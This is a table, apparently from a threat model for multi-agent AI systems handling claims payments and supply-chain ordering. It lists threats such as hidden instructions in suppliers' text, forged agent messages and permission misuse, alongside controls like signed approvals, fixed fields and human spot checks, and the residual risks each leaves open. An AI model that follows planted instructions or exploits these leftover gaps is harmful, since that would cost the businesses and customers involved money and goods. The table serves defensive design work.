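| Hidden instructions | Fixed fields; reading agents can't approve | Fixed fields; the planning model never reads suppliers' text | A misled reader can still enter false values |
| False data | Card and booking records | Customer orders and warehouse counts | Small, plausible lies |
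| Misuse of permissions | Bank details from the master record; payment limits | Order limits; no access to machines | Harm within the limits |
| Forged agent messages | Signed approval for each claim | Signed forecasts and orders | A genuine agent can sign a false message |
| Correlated failure | Separate evidence; random human checks | Independent data sources | A forgery that fits all the evidence |
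| Errors that spread or grow | Agents can't read each other's decisions | Only customers' orders count as demand; limits per cycle | Slow response to real changes in demand |
| Overloaded reviewers | Daily cap; unchecked claims stay unpaid | Fallback plan | Delays to honest claims and orders |
| Late discovery | Protected log; saved copies of memory | Staged release | Money already spent and materials already used |
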